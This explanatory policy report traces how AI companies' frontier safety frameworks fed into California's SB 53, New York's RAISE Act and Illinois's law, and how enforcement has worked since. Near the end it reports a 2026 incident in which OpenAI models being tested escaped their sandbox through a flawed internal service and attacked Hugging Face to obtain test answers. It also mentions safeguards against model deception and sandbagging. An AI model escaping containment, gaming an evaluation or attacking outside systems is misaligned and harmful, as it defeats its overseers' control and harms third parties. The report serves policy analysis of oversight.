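The California legislature credited companies with the central idea of its AI safety law. In a formal finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it said that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publication of frontier AI frameworks "as an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough.

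Companies published frontier safety frameworks before any law required one, though a non-profit organisation and several governments contributed to the idea. However, few of the definitions in the laws came from companies.

### What the companies published

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a framework. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs):

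- ASL-1 models pose no risk of catastrophe. The examples are a chess program and a language model from 2018.
- ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous abilities. They might offer information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be useful. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, here.
- ASL-3 models would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs of being able to copy themselves and keep running without human help.
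- Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

Each level requires one set of precautions against theft or escape of the model and another against misuse by customers. At ASL-3, for example, security must be good enough that criminals are unlikely to steal the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and needs to run. Anthropic's most demanding promise was to pause training or delay a release whenever its precautions were inadequate for its models' abilities.

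Anthropic modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. It credited the general approach to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR, and also mentioned policy proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names METR as the first to propose responsible scaling policies. Anthropic then promoted the idea to governments, writing in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, that it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

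OpenAI published its own *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 and rewrote it in April 2025. The 2025 version tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. A model reaches High for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice enough help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, to make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole laboratory process without a person. The framework requires strong safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nuclear and radiological weapons, which all the state laws list, are only a "research category" in the framework, meaning an area the company studies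 but does not yet track in full.

Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a Frontier Safety Framework, which calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The companies also borrowed from one another, and several shared the format by the time legislators began drafting. In footnotes, OpenAI compares its internal reports to those in Anthropic's policy and says that Meta's Frontier AI Framework informed OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track.

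### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK government announced that sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, had jointly promised to publish safety frameworks if they had not already done so. The deadline was the next summit, in France in early 2025. The number of signatories later rose to twenty, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS's 2026 comparison of nine texts on frontier AI.

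Each company agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk, unless reduced, would be "deemed intolerable". If precautions could not keep a model below the thresholds, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Under *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, companies were to assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They were also to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate".

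The commitments carried no penalty and let each company choose its own thresholds. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed in Seoul to develop shared thresholds, for example for models that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The state laws that followed still leave the choice of thresholds to the developer.

### SB 1047: the bill that asked for more

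In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month after strong opposition from the industry. It would have required much more than a published document. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the main provisions that its successor dropped:

- the ability to shut a model down completely;
- safety protocols, cybersecurity and that shutdown ability in place before training began;
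- yearly audits by independent assessors;
- reports of safety incidents within 72 hours;
- penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

The shutdown rule, or "kill switch", drew the most criticism. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but not copies that other people have downloaded, so critics saw the rule as a barrier to publishing models openly. SB 1047 would also have required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were. European experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in the EU would have found the bill too burdensome.

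In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. Yet the law he signed a year later also starts from the largest models, and it reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. A draft of that law would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers came to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, but legislators removed this requirement too. Industry's objections about cost and feasibility are a better guide to what changed between the two bills than Newsom's stated reason.

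### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements.

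The code's chapter on safety and security asks signatories for a framework much like the companies' own, with defined risk levels and regular reviews. A 2025 comparison by researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, cited by CSIS, found a great deal of agreement between company frameworks and the code. The code is stricter about outside evaluation. A developer must use independent evaluators unless its model is similar to one already known to be safe or it cannot find anyone qualified. Companies complained that the Act itself contained no such requirement. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, answered that companies should not "grade their own homework".

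The EU regime also covers harms that the American laws leave out, such as violations of fundamental rights and large-scale manipulation. Developers must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten, and harm to health, rights, property or the environment within fifteen.

### California's SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. After the veto, Newsom had asked academics and other experts for a report on frontier AI. The report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, outside evaluation and whistleblower protection. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes the bill as an attempt to carry out these recommendations with "a very light-touch approach". Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

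The law applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, an operation being a single arithmetic step. That is a hundred million billion billion steps, and the count includes later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a company must do four things:

1. Write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. This must cover ten subjects, including the company's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using its models internally.
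2. Publish a report with each new model that summarises the assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
3. Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
4. Send the same office regular summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

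Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about each model. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

This is a case of mandating, since the law requires a document that companies already wrote and supplies its own definition of catastrophic risk. It is also a case of pointing, because the company chooses the thresholds and the law then obliges it to follow them. Suppose one developer adds safeguards once a model can help a novice make a known pathogen, and another only once a model can help an expert make a new one. Both could comply with SB 53, as long as they published their thresholds and followed their frameworks.

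The statute's term, "frontier AI framework", is the title Meta had given its own document by early 2025. It is less similar to "responsible scaling policy" or "preparedness framework". The drafters may have copied the term from Meta, but this is unproven. The phrase is plain enough that they could have chosen it independently, especially after a summit at which companies had signed "Frontier AI Safety Commitments".

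### New York and Illinois borrow from California

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter before it was amended. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December but objected in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the legislature had agreed to amendments that aligned the Act with California's. Hochul signed them on 27 March 2026, and the amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

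MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) found that the amendments replaced much of the original text with California's. California's findings open with the claim that the state is "leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation and research", and the amending bill (New York State Assembly, 2026) uses the same sentence with New York's name instead. The bill also repeats, nearly word for word, the finding that companies had established frameworks voluntarily. New York's legislators therefore borrowed company practice through California's statute.

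New York's lawmakers kept some of their own provisions. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. They must explain "in detail" how they handle each of the ten subjects, while California requires only a description. Large developers must also file a statement of their main owners with the state's financial regulator and pay a share of the cost of supervision. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

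Illinois became the third state to enact such a law, in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as using "the same core regulatory template". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lists the ten subjects in California's wording, while its 72-hour deadline uses New York's phrase about facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. CSIS groups Illinois with the states that allow 15 days, but the enacted text gives 72 hours.

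Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. From 2028, when large developers must also start publishing a framework, they must hire an outside auditor to check whether they have complied. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and its fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. Under the version of the bill that the state senate passed, a company that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks the same maximum penalties as in New York. The Daily Herald, a newspaper in suburban Chicago, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

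### One definition through eight texts

The table traces the idea of catastrophic or severe harm from the company documents to the statutes. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Text | Size of harm | Kinds of harm | Who has the main duties | Deadline for reporting an incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | CBRN and cyber misuse; models that act and spread on their own | Anthropic | No legal deadline |
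| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | No figure | "Severe risks", with thresholds that each company sets | The signatories | None |
| SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | CBRN weapons; other grave harm to public safety | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations that cost at least $100 million to train | 72 hours |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | OpenAI | No legal deadline |
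| EU code, July 2025 | No single figure; one death is a serious incident | CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, threats to rights | Developers of models from 10²⁵ operations, or that the EU's AI Office designates | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| California SB 53 | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes without human oversight; escape from control | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
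| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours, or 24 |

The companies and the states disagree most about how large the harm must be. The statutory figure for deaths is dozens of times lower than "thousands", and the figure for damage is at least a hundred times lower than "hundreds of billions". Anthropic also counted only devastation that a model causes directly and that would not have happened without it. The state laws require only that the developer's model "materially contributes" to the harm. An attack that killed 300 people with a model's help would have been much smaller than both companies' examples of catastrophe but would easily meet the legal definition.

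The legal definition also has limits. The harm must arise from a single incident, so a model that helped thirty unconnected criminals kill two people each would not count, even though sixty people would have died. A model that merely repeats publicly available information does not count either. In New York and Illinois, a fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

Company documents already use the statutory numbers. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the Californian and European rules, and the document refers to more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It omits serious injuries, which the statute also counts. OpenAI also keeps its Preparedness Framework for its own planning, with a much higher threshold for catastrophic risk, and explains that the two frameworks may define the term differently.

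### Who supplied which part

Several parts of the laws did not come from companies. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report on models above that size. The state laws kept the number after President Trump revoked the order. According to CSIS, the order also served as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators, who settled on a threshold ten times lower.

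The lower European threshold covers many more known models. CSIS cites Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computing power went into known models. By May 2026, Epoch had identified only three models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. The true number above the American threshold is probably higher, because companies often don't publish enough for outsiders to make an estimate.

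Rules on data breaches and attacks on critical infrastructure used the 72-hour deadline before SB 1047 did. Revenue thresholds are common in state law, and California's social media law, AB 587, already had one. The figure of 50 people came from the state AI bills themselves. Other bills had used 100 deaths, California lowered the number to 50 in the final text of SB 53, and the other states followed.

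Advocacy groups, not companies, promoted SB 53. The California Legislature's analysis lists the bill's sources as Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Campaigners played a similar part in the laws on intimate images.

The statutes took safety frameworks and the practice of testing models against capability thresholds from the companies, but nearly all the numbers in them came from governments, advocates and legislators.

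### Why the texts are so alike

CSIS attributes the similarity to "coevolution": the same people worked on many of the texts between 2023 and 2025. Bengio publicly supported SB 1047 before helping to write the EU code. The Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani co-authored the Californian report and was vice-chair of another of the code's working groups. Some advocacy groups took part on both sides of the Atlantic, partly with money from the same donors, and state legislators coordinated with each other. Few companies can afford to build frontier models, so legislators everywhere also heard from the same ones.

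CSIS doubts that the likeness is mainly a "Brussels effect", the law professor Anu Bradford's term for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. One of the two authors advises a political group in the European Parliament and so has no obvious reason to understate the EU's influence.

Coevolution explains well why everyone arrived at a published framework with risk assessments. It explains less about the three state laws, which contain identical sentences that shared advisers alone would not produce. New York and Illinois copied California's wording. CSIS also recognises this and suggests that California's SB 53 created a "lock-in effect" once legislators had a version that a governor had signed.

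Its other main finding is that modest bills resembling industry practice became law, while the most demanding ones failed. The evidence fits this finding but is weaker than it looks, because the amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law descend from SB 53, which makes the three successes close to a single case. For the failures, CSIS has one vetoed bill and a series of clauses dropped during negotiation.

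Those missing clauses are still the best evidence of company influence. No later state bill in the comparison revived the kill switch. SB 53 gained a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 and lost it before the final vote. RAISE lost mandatory outside evaluation, its protection for whistleblowers and its ban on releasing high-risk models. CSIS attributes several of these losses at least partly to industry opposition. Comparing the wording of company policies with that of the enacted laws would miss this influence, because the deleted clauses don't appear in the laws.

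Illinois complicates the finding because it made independent audits compulsory, with the support of two leading developers, although such audits were not an established industry practice and SB 1047's audit requirement had failed. A better generalisation may be that bills pass when the largest companies can accept them, whether or not the companies already do what the bills require. That does not cover Europe, where the code kept outside evaluation, with exceptions, despite the companies' objections.

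### The promise to stop

Anthropic's policy of 2023, OpenAI's framework and the Seoul commitments all included a promise to hold back a model that the company could not make safe enough. None of the three state laws contains such a duty. They require a developer to review its assessments when deciding whether to release a model, but do not prescribe the decision. The original RAISE Act came closest, with its ban on unreasonably risky releases.

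A company's promise to stop can still have some legal force, because the company must comply with its own framework. But it can rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect that April was already 3.1.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. The decision was in keeping with the Seoul commitments, but CSIS uses it to show a gap in the law, since no authority could have forced it and another company might have released the model. Supporters of the lighter laws can answer that a ban on "unreasonable" risk gives developers little idea of what they may release, which resembles Hochul's objection to the original Act. A regulator would also need expertise that few state agencies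 have. These are reasonable arguments for starting with disclosure, but they are weaker arguments against going further, because the companies themselves had claimed to know when a risk would be intolerable.

Outside assessments also suggest that industry practice is a low standard to write into law. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous abilities linked to large-scale risks. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies' risk management, and the highest score was 34%. Both groups want stricter rules and chose their own criteria, so their scores are not neutral measurements. But California's legislators reached a similar, milder conclusion, finding voluntary reporting inconsistent and insufficient.

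### Bills and plans that companies write for legislators

In July 2025, while California and New York were still working on their bills, Anthropic also published a transparency framework that it said legislators could apply "at the federal, state, or international level". The framework would have required only the largest developers to disclose their safety practices. CSIS found this proposal and the Seoul commitments to be the lightest of the nine texts it compared, and was surprised that Anthropic's proposal contained no security measures, such as protection of model weights. Anthropic's own policy had treated these measures as essential since 2023.

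Anthropic's proposal and the final SB 53 share an approach in which large developers publish a safety document and nobody has to approve a model before its release. The proposal came early enough to have influenced the bill, but the report that Newsom commissioned had recommended transparency a month earlier, and the Assembly's analysis credits that report. SB 53 also requires more than the proposal did, including security practices and incident reports. Anthropic probably made the bill easier to pass by endorsing its approach, but there is no good evidence that the company supplied the text.

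In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, which follows the pattern of the state laws and would block states from regulating AI development for three years. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), on 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under that bill, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent.

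Safety advocates called Anthropic's bill weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They had reason to worry about the court test, because a model's danger may become clear only after its release, too late for an order to block it. Anthropic's bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. A single set of rules benefits companies that operate nationwide, but weaker federal rules would cost states protections they have only just enacted.

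In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a stronger plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would make risk assessments and outside testing mandatory, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and give the government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

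David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture" (rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control), Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge has some force against any company-drafted bill, because a large developer can afford evaluators and lawyers more easily than a new competitor can. It applies less well to Amodei's waiting period, which would delay the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

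## What changed once frontier frameworks had legal force

Since 1 January 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. Within the year, Anthropic dropped its best-known promise, a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking one of its promises, and the state sued OpenAI over a cyberattack its models carried out.

### The duty to follow the framework

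The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) obliges a large developer to write, publish and follow its own framework. Four details matter for enforcement:

- In the published version, the company may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.
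- The report on each new model must cover how far outside evaluators took part and what else the company did to fulfil the framework.
- The company must review the framework at least once a year. The 30-day deadline for publishing a new version and a justification applies only to material changes.
- The penalty of up to $1 million depends on the severity of the violation. It covers breaking the framework, failing to publish or report something, and making a materially false or misleading statement about compliance.

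A company is not penalized for a false statement if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. The act has no such exception for breaking the framework itself. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties.

The law sets no minimum level of safety. A developer chooses its own thresholds, and although it must describe how it uses outside assessors, it can comply by saying that it rarely uses them. It has to reduce a serious risk it discovers only if it promised to do so in its framework. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the analysis that legislators had before the final vote, acknowledged that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

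Earlier versions of the act were tougher. The same analysis lists changes made "to address opposition concerns", and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Legislators dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, added the good-faith exception, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The new maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, with revenue just above $500 million. The act does not explain how to count violations, so it is unclear whether a company that skips a weekly check for a year has broken the law once or 52 times.

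### Two developers with the same lapse

Alder and Birch are two invented companies. Alder's framework promises that an outside laboratory will test every new model for biological weapons risk for at least four weeks before release. Birch's framework promises "appropriate testing for biological risk". A competitor is about to launch, so each company releases its new model after one week of testing by its own staff.

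Alder has broken its framework and could face a penalty of up to $1 million. If its release report claims that the company followed the framework, it has probably committed a second violation. The public faces the same risk from Birch's model, but Birch can argue that one week was appropriate, and that would be hard to disprove. It risks a penalty only if it lies, for example by reporting that an outside laboratory took part.

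Alder could have avoided the problem by changing its framework first. The 30 days for publishing a change start when the change is made, and the act does not require advance notice. Read literally, the act would let Alder cut the four weeks to one on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework weeks later. That would be risky, because the old promise would still be on its website and the attorney general could call it misleading. If Alder published the change and its reasons on Monday, there would probably be no violation. Like this act, a law that enforces a platform's terms of service gives the company a reason to promise less.

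### Frameworks for the law and frameworks for the company

Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025. According to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025), it was the first major technology company to do so. Anthropic had endorsed the law, partly because it left developers flexibility in how they implement safety measures. The company kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy, which it still calls voluntary. OpenAI likewise has one framework for the legal rules and another, the Preparedness Framework, for its own planning.

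A company with separate voluntary and legal frameworks could abandon a promise in the voluntary one without changing the legal one. It is unclear whether SB 53 permits this. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and the voluntary documents fit that description well. The attorney general could therefore argue that both are binding. A company would answer that it published only one of them to comply with the act. Even if the company is right, the act still prohibits it from making misleading statements in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk.

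### Anthropic drops the promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the promise to pause, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces to the policy's first version. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation to Business Insider. The new version includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors and a section of recommendations for the whole industry.

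Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who joined after the company made the original commitments, argued for the change. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* summarises the argument as being that specific commitments had been a mistake and aspirational goals would work better. Anthropic also thought that, given the competition, following the old rule blindly would not make the world safer. This is a serious argument, because if one careful company stops while the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful companies. But the original policy did not make the pause depend on what competitors did, and a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would be expensive.

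Other parts of the policy became stronger. Anthropic described the revision as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Version 3.0 provides for Risk Reports, with rules on their timing, publication and outside review. The policy has also changed more often. Anthropic lists four versions between 24 February and 26 May 2026, as many as in the previous two and a half years.

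Two months before version 3.0, Anthropic argued that SB 53 would keep companies from abandoning their transparency commitments "quietly". Publication did let everyone see that the promise to pause was gone, and Anthropic gave its reasons, but the company did not have to restore the promise.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI made some of its commitments conditional before SB 53 passed. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

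In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines, according to the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, cited in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. For Anthropic at least, this finding matches the company's own account.

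Competition is enough to explain most of the retreat, and none of this shows that legal liability caused it. OpenAI added its competitor clause five months before Newsom signed SB 53, and Anthropic blamed competition. Liability could still have played some part, since a company might prefer not to mention its lawyers' advice. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that making frameworks binding did not stop companies from weakening them.

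### The first alleged breach

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. A few days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating California's SB 53. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

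OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that it needed them only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods, which it believed the model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

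The dispute is partly about what the framework means. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the relevant documents and did not find them ambiguous. The dispute is also about the facts. OpenAI admitted that it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

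OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and judged whether the model met the condition. The ambiguity may protect it in court, much as Birch's vague wording would. It also makes the framework less useful, because outsiders could not have known before the release which safeguards OpenAI had to apply. If OpenAI had clarified the wording a month earlier, critics could have objected before the model was available. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets".

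The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny any investigation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To get an accurate result, it had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to KQED, the test environment's only route to the internet was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, because they had inferred that it might store the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before OpenAI had linked it to the test.

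SB 53 arguably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. The act defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and nobody was hurt. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED understood the exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, but a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit deception.

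But the state considered the incident below the law's threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Part of the gap in coverage was deliberate, because a late amendment limited certain kinds of incident to those that result in harm. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both the current law and the original bill, SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047, although he had also told KQED that the current law is strong.

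In August the attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation. The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena served on OpenAI in late September. In mid-November the state sued. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes. It also alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI had recently admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

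California's complaint against OpenAI alleges a breach of internal policies and misleading safety claims, which are close to what SB 53 punishes. But its caption cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Those older laws let a court order OpenAI to change how it works, as the state wants, while SB 53 provides only for a penalty. SB 53 could still play a part, because the unfair competition law lets the attorney general treat a breach of another statute as an unlawful business practice. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

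The complaint also shows how hard it is to check a developer's conduct from outside. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. Johnson (2026) adds in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that METR, the non-profit that tests AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test.

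Other states also turned to general law. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes a joint letter arguing that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes.

OpenAI publicly supported SB 53 in August, a month after the attack, as part of an effort to "raise the safety and security bar across the industry". An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the company might sincerely want to prevent a disaster and also benefit from an obstacle to its competitors. OpenAI gave up little by supporting SB 53, since it already had to comply with it.

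### Is publication enough?

In November 2025 ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) published a critique of SB 53 as a model for federal law. It called the act a good first step for California but found four things missing:

- A way to verify compliance. The state has to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.
- Any standard for the promises. A company could write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant.
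- A way to update the rules. California's legislature can amend a law quickly, but Congress often takes years.
- Emergency powers for a government that learns of an imminent catastrophe.

ARI also warned that a company could drop a commitment simply by publishing a new policy. Anthropic did this with its voluntary framework three months later.

The concern about verification is well founded. Under SB 53, inside information comes mainly from whistleblowers, but the act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a skipped test has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Late amendments also removed contractors from the act's protection.

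The main defence is that publication gives outsiders documents they can compare and use as leverage. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a breach only because it had both a written rule and a public report on the model. Without the framework, critics could have called the release careless but not a breach. However, the documents must be detailed for this to work, and an outsider who finds a breach can only complain to the attorney general or the press.

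*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, makes a broader argument. AI changes so fast that a detailed rule may be wrong by the time it takes effect, but waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own precautions while the state collects evidence that legislators can use later. From January 2027, for example, the state must publish yearly summaries of the incidents reported to it, and its technology department must recommend updates to the definitions of who is covered.

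The Hugging Face attack is awkward for this argument, because the law's reporting system failed to collect evidence of the most important incident of its first year. The Carnegie writers accept that the state needs enough information about serious incidents and better independent evaluation. They are not detached observers, since one of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the report that shaped SB 53 and has since joined Anthropic. But they and ARI both want stronger verification, and they disagree mainly about whether a law without it is a sound place to start.

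### What audits and a reasonableness standard would change

Legislators have written two requirements that go beyond publication. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and New York's original RAISE Act included a duty to have reasonable safeguards. Alder and Birch would fare differently under these requirements.

| | Alder (precise promise) | Birch (vague promise) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Liable, if the attorney general learns of the lapse | Probably not liable |
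| Illinois, with audits | Liable, and the auditor will probably find the lapse | The auditor will probably find that it complied |
| A duty to act reasonably | Liable if one week of in-house testing was unreasonable | Liable on the same terms |

An audit makes a breach easier to discover, but the auditor measures a company against the company's own framework. If nothing else changes, audits give companies more reason to write vaguely, because a precise promise becomes more likely to lead to a penalty. Auditors could still help by reporting clauses that are too vague to check. Illinois companies must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit, which would make such comments visible.

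Under a reasonableness standard, Birch would gain much less from its vague wording. A court would ask what a careful developer would have done with a model of that ability, and could use other companies' frameworks as evidence, so Alder's four-week rule could count against Birch. The companies with the most detailed frameworks would help set the standard for everyone else.

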